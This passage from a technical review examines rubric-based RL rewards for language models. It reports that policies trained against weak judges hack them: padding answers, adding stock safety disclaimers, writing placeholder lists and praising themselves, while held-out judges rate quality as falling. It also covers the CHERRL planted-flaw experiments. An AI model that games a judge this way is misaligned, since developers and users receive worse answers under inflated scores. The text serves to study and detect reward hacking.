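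The science prompts matched GPQA-Diamond's subjects, and the rubrics came from reference answers, so the reward favoured correct conclusions. The result is a good sign that the policy got more science questions right, but it doesn't show whether the policy's medical advice became safer or its explanations clearer. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled analysis of reward hacking.

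### Checklists and preference pairs

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with a wider range of rewards, but it trains with DPO instead of GRPO. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each of 130,000 real user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored both responses on every checklist item, with help from programs for items that could be checked exactly. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the starting model to prefer the response with the higher weighted score.

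The training was then repeated with the better response chosen either by a learned reward model (Skywork or ArmoRM) or by a plain rating from the same 72-billion-parameter judge, using a nearly identical prompt without the checklist.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
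| Skywork | 78.5 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 78.3 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Plain rating | 77.8 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 80.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows specific instructions (the IFEval column gives the strict score per instruction). The last two are win rates in general conversation. Only the checklist improved all five scores, although its gain on IFEval is 0.4 points and the paper reports moderate variance on that benchmark. The plain rating lowered all five, even though it used the same judge as the checklist.

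The title is too broad, however, because training with Skywork raised the AlpacaEval score by 11.3 points and training with the checklist raised it by 2.7. The checklist's clearest lead is on FollowBench, where a response counts only if it satisfies every constraint, so the test closely resembles the reward. The method of writing the checklists also mattered. When a model wrote them from the instruction alone, without first seeing flawed responses, the trained policy scored below the starting model on all four IFEval measures.

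Both reward models picked the preferred answer more often than the checklist did in most categories of RewardBench, a test of reward accuracy. On safety, Skywork scored 93.0 and the checklist scored 71.4. Accuracy on fixed answer pairs therefore poorly predicted which reward would train the better policy.

DPO also gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the judge. The starting model wrote all the responses before training began, so a judging error could affect training only if it already appeared in those samples. GRPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes, so it also rewards exploits that emerge during training. Even so, early versions of the checklist model sometimes wrote a high-level overview instead of an answer. The researchers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly, without excess material, and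 in a suitable tone.

### Logic problems with checkable steps

*Rubric as Reward*, an ICLR 2026 study, uses GRPO on logic problems, with a rubric of five criteria. Programs check the final answer, the format and, using the logic solver Z3, the validity of each step. The other two criteria, whether the response uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete, require judgement.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under five rewards and tested it on 166 hard problems. The rubric of machine-checked criteria did best, with 86 problems correct (51.8%) compared with 75 for the baseline, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. By a standard paired test, this 11-problem gain would be statistically significant only if the two models' results differed on about 30 problems or fewer.

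The study also found that separate criteria worked better than the same checks combined into a single composite. GRPO uses only the total score, so splitting a score into criteria can help only if it changes the totals, for example by giving partial credit to a response with a wrong answer but mostly valid steps.

The paper's most useful finding for open-ended tasks is that runs with nearly the same accuracy had substantially different scores on the individual criteria. Training tended to improve the checkable criteria while the two softer ones got worse, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". Comparing the runs on accuracy alone would have missed these differences.

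### Expert rubrics for search queries

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric with a reward that a program can compute. The team, at the investment company Vanguard, was motivated by financial search but trained and tested on Natural Questions, a public set of general questions. The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewrites each question as a search query, and a fixed search system then retrieves passages.

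Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, which are whether a rewrite keeps the question's intent, keeps its key names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. A judge scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion. The rubric supplied 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward, and a graded measure of retrieval success supplied the rest.

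| Method | Answer in top 3 | Answer in top 10 | Groups with unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% | 83.32% | – |
| Rewriting by prompting alone | 67.90% | 80.60% | – |
| GRPO, hit or miss | 67.96% | 80.82% | 6.5% |
| GRPO, graded retrieval | 71.94% | 81.96% | 41.4% |
| GRPO, graded retrieval with 15% rubric | 74.00% | 83.94% | 44.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points compares the rubric reward with the hit-or-miss reward, which produced worse results than not rewriting the question at all. Compared with no rewriting, the rubric reward gained 2.1 points in the top 3 and 0.6 in the top 10. The other two rubric weights gave almost the same results.

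Bansal and colleagues emphasise that a finer reward gives GRPO more groups to learn from. In the last two rows, adding the rubric improved retrieval but barely changed the share of groups with unequal rewards, so the content of the criteria probably mattered too. No run used the rubric alone, so its effect without the retrieval score is unknown.

The shared-judge objection has little force against this study, because a program measures retrieval and the two models that rated the answers took no part in training. A separate, fixed model wrote those answers from the retrieved passages. With three passages, the average rating rose from 7.43 out of 10 under graded retrieval to at most 7.55 with the rubric. The gain is small, but it is very unlikely to come from the policy exploiting a judge's preferences, since the judges never saw its queries. Such exploitation would be much easier for a policy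 that writes a whole medical answer.

### Random rewards as a control

All four studies trained Qwen models, which can improve under rewards that contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. They report that accuracy rose by 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers, 24.1 from rewarding incorrect answers, 21.4 from random rewards and 13.8 from rewarding the format alone.

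Random rewards shouldn't teach the model anything, because on average they push each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.9 when the model generated it stops being pushed down once its probability falls below 0.72, but the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits. Clipping therefore favors the model's existing habits, and for this model one such habit, reasoning in the style of computer code, may be associated with correct answers. If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear in runs that make a single update per batch, where clipping rarely applies.

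Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes work that found the clipping bias too small to carry a signal. It also cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose baselines fall short of official or standardised results. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

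In the original experiments, the gains from useless rewards were largely confined to Qwen. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, according to *Checking the Checkers*. But model family may not be the deciding factor. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the effect of training OLMo-2 checkpoints on random rewards depended on the starting checkpoint and the information in the prompt.

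For rubric studies, this mostly undermines comparisons between a trained Qwen model and the same model before training. Comparing two rewards is safer, because any general benefit of running GRPO should appear in both trained models. Gunjal and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found a 12-point gap between their plain rating and their best rubric reward. In the checklist study, training on plain ratings made a Qwen model worse on every benchmark, so these models don't improve under every reward.

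Memorised test answers are also unlikely to explain the HealthBench results, since the benchmark came out after Qwen2.5. Memorisation could more easily explain the GPQA-Diamond result, which is the best answer to the shared-judge objection, because that benchmark is older than Qwen2.5.

A simple, direct control would keep the prompts, judge and rubrics the same but shuffle the scores among the responses in each group. Any gains the policy made with shuffled scores would not be due to the rubric. It would also help to repeat the comparison on a second model family, since Shao and colleagues recommend testing on diverse models.

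*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B met 33% of medical rubrics when given only the prompt and 78% when also given the rubric. Some of that increase is copying, because criteria often state the facts that a response should include. But training could still raise a rubric score a lot by teaching the model what to mention, without improving its medical knowledge.

### Final scores and earlier peaks

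Most of these results are single scores from the end of training. Suppose a policy trained with one reward scores 36% at step 100 but falls to 32% by step 300, while a policy trained with another reward rises steadily to 33%. The second reward gives the higher final score, but a developer who stopped at step 100 would have done better with the first. In Zhang and colleagues' longer runs, described earlier, scores also rose and then fell when the rubrics were unrefined.

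Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench scores therefore can't show whether the rubric-trained policies were still improving at step 300 or had already peaked. The policy trained on the plain rating might have peaked earlier and then declined, in which case part of the 12-point gap would reflect the choice of stopping point. Finding the peak requires grading saved checkpoints with a measure other than the training reward.

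Training comparisons should also include response length. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is given the rubric. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, this method reached its peak quality with responses about half as long as GRPO's.

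## Training runs graded by a second judge

The training reward can keep rising after the quality of the policy's responses has peaked. To find that peak, a developer can save the policy at regular intervals and have a stronger judge grade each saved copy. The training judge has to use little compute because it grades every response during training, but the second judge grades only a sample and can use far more. Training doesn't use the second judge's scores, so it can't reward the policy for exploiting that judge's mistakes.

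The developer then compares the two scores over time. If both rise, the policy is probably improving. If only the training judge's score rises, the policy is gaining reward that the stronger, held-out judge would not give. If the held-out judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises, the policy is over-optimised, and an earlier checkpoint was better.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

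The design goes back to Gao and colleagues, who used it in 2022 to study learned reward models. Paying people to grade so many checkpoints would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

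They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the proxy's favourite. The gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, with separate values for each method. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $x=d/d^*$, the fraction of the peak gain that remains is $x(1-\log x)$, whatever the coefficients. At twice the peak distance, 61% of the peak gain remains, and at about 2.7 times, none does.

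The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. This reduces the concern that they found these formulas by trying several. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

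*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train no separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of training data. In its model, the largest possible gain grows roughly like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. More data therefore helps slowly, because increasing $M$ from 30,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%.

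These results don't transfer directly to rubrics, which people or models write instead of fitting them to comparisons. The held-out score also means something different. Gao and colleagues' gold model defined quality in their experiment because it had produced all the labels, but a stronger judge using a rubric can be wrong.

### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues applied the design to rubrics in four GRPO runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, with one run per domain using a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another using a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the checkpoints with the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge.

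Their main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. Let $n_k$ be 1 if the training judge now passes criterion $k$ after failing it earlier in training, and let $u_k$ be 1 if all three panel members say the response does not meet it. Then

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,n_k\,u_k}{\sum_k w_k\,n_k}$$

where the sums cover all the evaluation prompts. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 10, 7 and 3, and the panel unanimously rejects the one worth 7, the rate is 7/20, or 35%. If even one panel member accepts a criterion, it doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

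With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. By the end of the weak-judge medical run, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for things the panel agreed were not in the response.

The starting levels are weak evidence of exploitation, because a criterion whose verdict has just changed is more likely than most to be a borderline case, and GPT-4o-mini made many false passes before any training. The rise is better evidence, but part of it could have another cause. For example, if the judge newly credits 100 points early in training, 39 of them wrongly, and only 20 later, 13 of them wrongly, the rate rises from 39% to 65% even though the judge makes fewer new mistakes. A rising rate shows that real improvements make up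 a shrinking share of the new credit, which could happen because the policy has found new exploits or because it has run out of things to improve.

Larger policies showed the same pattern. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel scored these policies higher than the small one, but all three ended with similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge. Its scores therefore didn't show the benefit of using a larger policy, even one more than four times the size.

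The panel's scores show how much of the improvement was real. In the weak-judge medical run, the policy's score under a unanimity rule rose from 24.6% to 37.9% at step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. In the science run, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7%, then slipped to 35.3%. The real gains stopped about halfway through training, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues write in their abstract that gains from weak judges "do not transfer" to the panel, which is too strong for the medical run, where the policy finished 11 points above its starting score.

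HealthBench gives a check with different prompts, physicians' rubrics and another judge, GPT-4.1. These are the scores on 1,000 conversations:

| Training judge | Before training | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.4% | 29.3% (step 200) | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4% | 31.9% (step 350) | 31.6% |

The paper reports that the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the loss is 19% when calculated from the paper's scores. Stopping that run at step 200 would have avoided a loss of about 1.5 points. The stronger judge raised the peak by more than 2.5 points, so early stopping would have closed only part of the gap between the two runs.

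The decline was also gentler than the curve from Gao and colleagues would predict. They found that, without a KL penalty, the policy's distance from its starting point grew roughly in proportion to training steps. If that held here, the policy at step 450 would be 2.25 times as far from its starting point as it was at the peak, and it should have kept 43% of its gain, but it kept 81%. Mahmoud and colleagues did use a small KL penalty, which would slow the policy's movement, so we can't conclude from this comparison that rubric rewards follow a different curve.

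### Three kinds of judge error

To find out what the weak judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each rejected pass, along with the explanations from the training judge and the panel. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence about the requirement that the training judge had failed to enforce, and a smaller model sorted the sentences. The errors fell mainly into three groups, illustrated here with invented responses:

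- **Partial credit for compound criteria.** A criterion asks for three symptoms with an explanation of each. The response lists three symptoms and explains one, and the judge passes it.
- **Implicit content treated as explicit.** A criterion asks why doctors correct only part of a deficit at first. The response recommends a partial correction without giving a reason, and the judge fills in the reason itself.
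- **Imprecise matching.** A criterion requires the response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The response says that blood volume changes in pregnancy, and the judge accepts the right topic in place of the right claim.

Each error lets the policy earn full credit for less work. Mentioning a topic is easier than making a specific claim about it, and giving a recommendation is easier than justifying it. Clearer instructions may not help much, because the grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing.

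The classification assumes that the panel is right. The instructions required GPT-5.4 to begin every sentence with "The verifier failed because it", so it had no way to report that the training judge was right. The three groups describe how GPT-4o-mini and the panel disagree, and in some cases the panel may have read a criterion too strictly.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

A judge that made none of these errors would still apply the rubric as written. To test whether that is enough, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the final policy from the strong-judge medical run on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the final policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it judged the same answers without it.

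The same three models judged with and without the rubric, so a difference in judging ability can't explain the reversal. On the 432 prompts where a majority vote produced a winner both times, the winner was the same on only 120. In 304 of the other 312, the majority chose the trained model when using the rubric and the starting model when judging without it.

For the rubric-free comparison, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The researchers repeated this with HealthBench conversations, which the policy had not trained on.

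| Rating | Medical prompts: before / after | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 / 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 / 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 / 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 / 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 / 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 / 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training improved completeness, the quality that a list of required contents measures best, but made the answers much less concise. The verdicts on individual criteria match this. By weight, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The audit of rubric weights showed that RubricHub puts about 90% of its weight on presence criteria, so neglecting the rest barely reduced the policy's reward.

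Some of the rubric gain was useful. Nearly half came from criteria that require a specific statement, and the panel, not a weak judge, confirmed that the answers contained those statements. But criteria for safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor, made up only 8.4% of the weight and produced over a fifth of the gain. Training raised the share of these criteria that the policy met from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges without the rubric rated its answers slightly less safe. Adding a standard disclaimer seems to have earned points without making the advice safer.

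Ratings declined less on HealthBench. Among conversations with a clear winner both times, judges without the rubric preferred the starting model 57% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's better balance between presence and absence criteria. That could explain a smaller gain in rubric score, but not the milder rubric-free ratings, because the policy had trained on RubricHub and the judges saw no rubric. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less on these conversations, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times on the medical prompts.

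The policy's HealthBench score rose by nearly 10 points in this run, while judges not given a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench conversations slightly worse overall. A higher HealthBench score therefore doesn't guarantee better answers, and this applies to the training comparisons in the previous section, including the scores that Gunjal and colleagues report.

The rubric-free judges were not neutral either. They were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is sensible for grading medical answers, but the error-prone list closely matches what training had produced. The judges also rated conciseness and relevance on separate scales, both of which penalise padding. With more neutral instructions, their preference for the starting model might have been smaller than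 78.4%. The drop in factual correctness, which all three judges reported, is harder to attribute to the judges' taste.

### Longer answers and more false claims

During the strong-judge medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of factual claims rose along with the number of false ones. To see how these changes were related, Mahmoud and colleagues compared eight checkpoints on the same prompts. They first subtracted each prompt's average, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the effect of training.

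Answers that met more presence criteria than usual for their prompt tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and include more false claims (0.20). But meeting presence criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). This suggests that the answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. Scores on the factual correctness scale would fall either way, because they depend on the number of errors per answer. A patient acting on the advice may also care more about the number of errors than the rate.

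Whether a response met the absence criteria had no correlation with its length and a slight negative correlation with its share of false claims (−0.12). This is weak evidence that these criteria measure accuracy and that giving them more weight could help.

These correlations don't prove that presence criteria caused the longer answers. Rubric scores, answer length and the number of claims all rose during training, so they would correlate even if something else made the answers longer. A direct test would be to train two policies on the same prompts and change only the balance of the rubric. The paper lists this kind of experiment as future work.

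Comparing all four runs shows that length can't be the whole explanation for lower quality:

| Run | Growth in length | Change in overall rating without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

The second row differs slightly from the −1.02 given earlier for the same run. Within each field, training with the weak judge led to longer answers and a larger decline in quality. But the weak-judge science run lost more quality than the strong-judge medical run even though its answers grew less, so false credit probably did some harm apart from the added length.

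The strong judge reduced the decline by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. But even in the science run, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons with its starting model.

### The undropped runs in *Rubric Dropout*

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose leaving out random rubric criteria during training as a remedy. Their baseline runs used the full rubric, so they are a second test of ordinary rubric training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The held-out judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token.

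Every 20 steps, both judges graded answers to prompts from other benchmarks. The medical prompts were the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench-Hard, and the science prompts were 368 questions from ResearchQA, a test of scholarly question answering. These prompts had different rubrics from those used in training, so the policy couldn't score well just by learning which facts a particular training rubric rewarded.

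On HealthBench-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter policy's held-out score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, the held-out score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The smaller policies followed the same pattern.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard: peak / late | ResearchQA: peak / late |
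|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 19.8% / 16.3% | 50.3% / 34.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | 27.9% / 23.2% | 63.2% / 41.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2% / 28.2% | 67.5% / 50.4% |

Each peak is the best of about 30 evaluations, so it probably includes some luck. Luck could explain part of the 3-to-5-point declines in medicine, but not the 16-to-22-point declines in science.

By step 600, GPT-4o-mini passed 89.5% of the ResearchQA criteria for the largest policy's answers, and Claude passed 46.0%. GPT-4o-mini failed only 0.1% of criteria that Claude passed, so almost all the disagreements were over criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude failed. The reward on the science training prompts averaged 94.8% late in the run, so GRPO was learning from the few points that still separated the responses. A judge this lenient may have judged many of those points wrongly.

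The late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but contain little information. In science, every late answer also reached the maximum length. Some may have been cut off before they got to content that the criteria require, so truncation could account for part of the 21.5-point fall. Readers would still get worse answers, but a developer might fix that part with a length penalty or a higher limit.

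The size of the decline depends heavily on the setup. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same training judge and the same collection of science rubrics, but their panel's score fell by only about half a point after its peak. The two studies used different policies, training settings and test prompts, and neither isolates which of these caused the smaller decline. The studies are also not fully independent, since both come largely from Scale AI and share an author.

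### Which judge changed?

All of this evidence relies on language models as held-out judges, which might be biased against the trained policy. Yang and colleagues reply that a fixed bias would shift every point on a judge's curve by the same amount, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises.

The reply also covers judges with steady error rates. Suppose a judge passes a share $a$ of the criteria that a response meets and a share $b$ of those it doesn't. If the policy really meets a share $q$, the judge's score is

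$$b+(a-b)\,q$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$, this score rises and falls with $q$. Two judges could then give different scores, but their scores would move in the same direction. If the scores move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed during training, unless the judges differ in how accurately they grade different kinds of criteria and the policy has improved on one kind while getting worse on another.

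The argument doesn't show which judge's errors changed. Yang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that their test can't rule out that the held-out judge's errors depend on the policy. Answer length is the obvious concern, because if Claude overlooks correct statements more often in long answers, its score will fall as answers grow, even if the policy still meets just as many criteria. The answers did grow, so the divergence alone can't rule this out.

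Other evidence suggests that the training judge was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues counted credit as exploited only when models from three companies all rejected it. These unanimous rejections matched experts' "fail" labels about as well as individual panel members' judgments did, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. Readers can also easily see for themselves that the placeholder lists in the late science answers are poor content. It is much more likely that GPT-4o-mini accepted empty text than that every stronger model developed the same new blind spot.

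The expert labels covered answers from GPT-4 models, however, and neither study asked people to grade the answers that training produced. Biases shared by the held-out judges could therefore affect the size of the reported declines, especially in the rubric-free ratings. Experts could check this by rating a few hundred answers from the start, peak and end of a run, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. Some answers should be cut to equal length to separate a dislike of long answers from a loss of content.

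Chance also makes the results uncertain, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and Yang and colleagues ran their baselines only once. Mahmoud and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the choice of evaluation prompts but not for variation between training runs. A second run might peak 100 steps earlier or lose twice as much. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the training judge's scores outpaced the held-out scores in two fields and for policies from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, though every policy was a Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 model.

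## Experiments with a flaw planted in the judge

When two judges' scores diverge, a developer learns that something has gone wrong but not exactly what. The true quality of the answers is still unknown, because the stronger judge only estimates it. A judge also has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one the policy is exploiting or at which step it started. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by planting a known flaw in the reward and observing how the policy responds.

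*Countdown-Code* (2026) takes a similar approach with a mathematical task. The model can solve the problem or tamper with the tests that check its solution, and the researchers can tell which it did. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment of this kind for rubric rewards, called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

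### A bonus for one feature

CHERRL uses two judges, both Qwen3.5-27B. The "clean" judge scores a response against its rubric in the usual way. The second judge looks only for one feature that the researchers have chosen, and the response gets a bonus if it has that feature:

$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers tried four features:

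- **Words:** for instruction-following prompts, "empower" and related words; for health prompts, closing phrases such as "feel free".
- **Tone:** blessings and polite or reassuring closings.
- **Self-praise:** a statement that the response is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

Suppose a group of four responses has clean scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the worst one praises itself. The planted flaw raises its reward to 0.9, equal to that of the best response, and changes its advantage from −1.39 to +0.96. Most natural flaws are much smaller. In a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, wrongly passing one criterion adds only 0.1.

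Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on prompts from either VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, or HealthBench. Four features and two datasets made eight settings.

### Dating the onset

The onset of hacking is the first step at which two measures both pass a threshold. The first is the average gap between the full reward and the clean score. The reward and the score differ only by the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that one output in five received it. The second is the prevalence of the shortcut, the share of high-scoring outputs (those with a reward of at least 0.99) in which a pattern-matching program finds the feature.

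The researchers average each measure over five steps and try three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the 12 combinations gives an estimate of the onset. They use the most common estimate and report the earliest and latest as a range.

| Prompts | Planted feature | Onset | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
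| Health | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Health | Format | none | – | – |
| Instructions | Tone | none | – | – |

Six of the eight settings produced hacking. In those runs, the full reward kept climbing after the onset while the clean score fell or levelled off. However, neither measure assesses quality, so the onset marks when the shortcut became common, not when the answers got worse. The prevalence measure is also biased towards finding the shortcut, because a response without the bonus needs a clean score of 0.99 to count as high-scoring, while one with it needs only 0.49.

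### The cost in later tests

Wang and colleagues tested each trained model on a benchmark for its training task, either IFBench for instruction following or HealthBench for health. They also used two general benchmarks, WritingBench and Arena-Hard. In Arena-Hard, a language model compares chat answers in pairs.

| Training | Task benchmark | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
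| Instructions: clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instructions: words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions: format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Health: before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Health: clean reward | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Health: words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Health: tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Health: self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Self-praise did the most damage. The health model trained with it scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 42.8 before any training. The word and tone bonuses erased most of the health models' gain from training but left them slightly above their starting point. All three hacked instruction-following models scored lower than they had before training.

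Some of these effects barely showed up in Arena-Hard scores. The word and tone health models scored about the same as the clean one, and the self-praising instruction-following model beat its clean counterpart by two points despite having the worst IFBench score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model judging Arena-Hard may also give higher scores to the same patterns. A developer who checked only a general chat benchmark could easily miss the problem.

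The clean runs, in which the reward had no planted bonus, also lowered some scores. Training on instructions lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.3 to 8.5, and training on health prompts lowered the WritingBench score from 4.5 to 4.1. The judge still had its own biases in these runs, and the policy may have exploited errors like those that GPT-4o-mini made in ordinary runs.

To check the clean judge, two of the researchers scored outputs from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores were reasonably close to the judge's, differing by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. But an average over several runs can't show whether the judge's scores became too high as the outputs changed. The onset dates are more reliable because the clean score cancels out of the reward gap.

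### Which features the policy finds first

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how soon a policy finds a flaw. They argue that it depends on whether the feature tends to occur in good answers early in training. To measure this, they count a response as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Using the first 60 steps, they divide the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does:

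$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{s/(1-s)}{u/(1-u)}$$

where $s$ is the share of successful responses that have the feature and $u$ is the share of unsuccessful ones that do. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. At 0.53, the value for self-praise on instructions, if 10% of unsuccessful responses praised themselves, about 5.6% of successful ones would.

Within each set of prompts, a higher odds ratio always goes with an earlier onset. Across all six runs the rank correlation is −0.83, but two unrelated rankings of six items would correlate at least that strongly, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation also comes from the two self-praise runs. Among the other four runs it is only −0.4, and two of those four features are nearly the same, since "feel free" is itself a polite closing.

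The researchers repeated two settings with other bonus sizes, and the results weaken their claim further.

| Bonus | Health, words: odds ratio / onset | Instructions, format: odds ratio / onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 / 133 | 0.88 / 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 / 91 | 0.86 / 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 / 70 | 0.95 / 262 |

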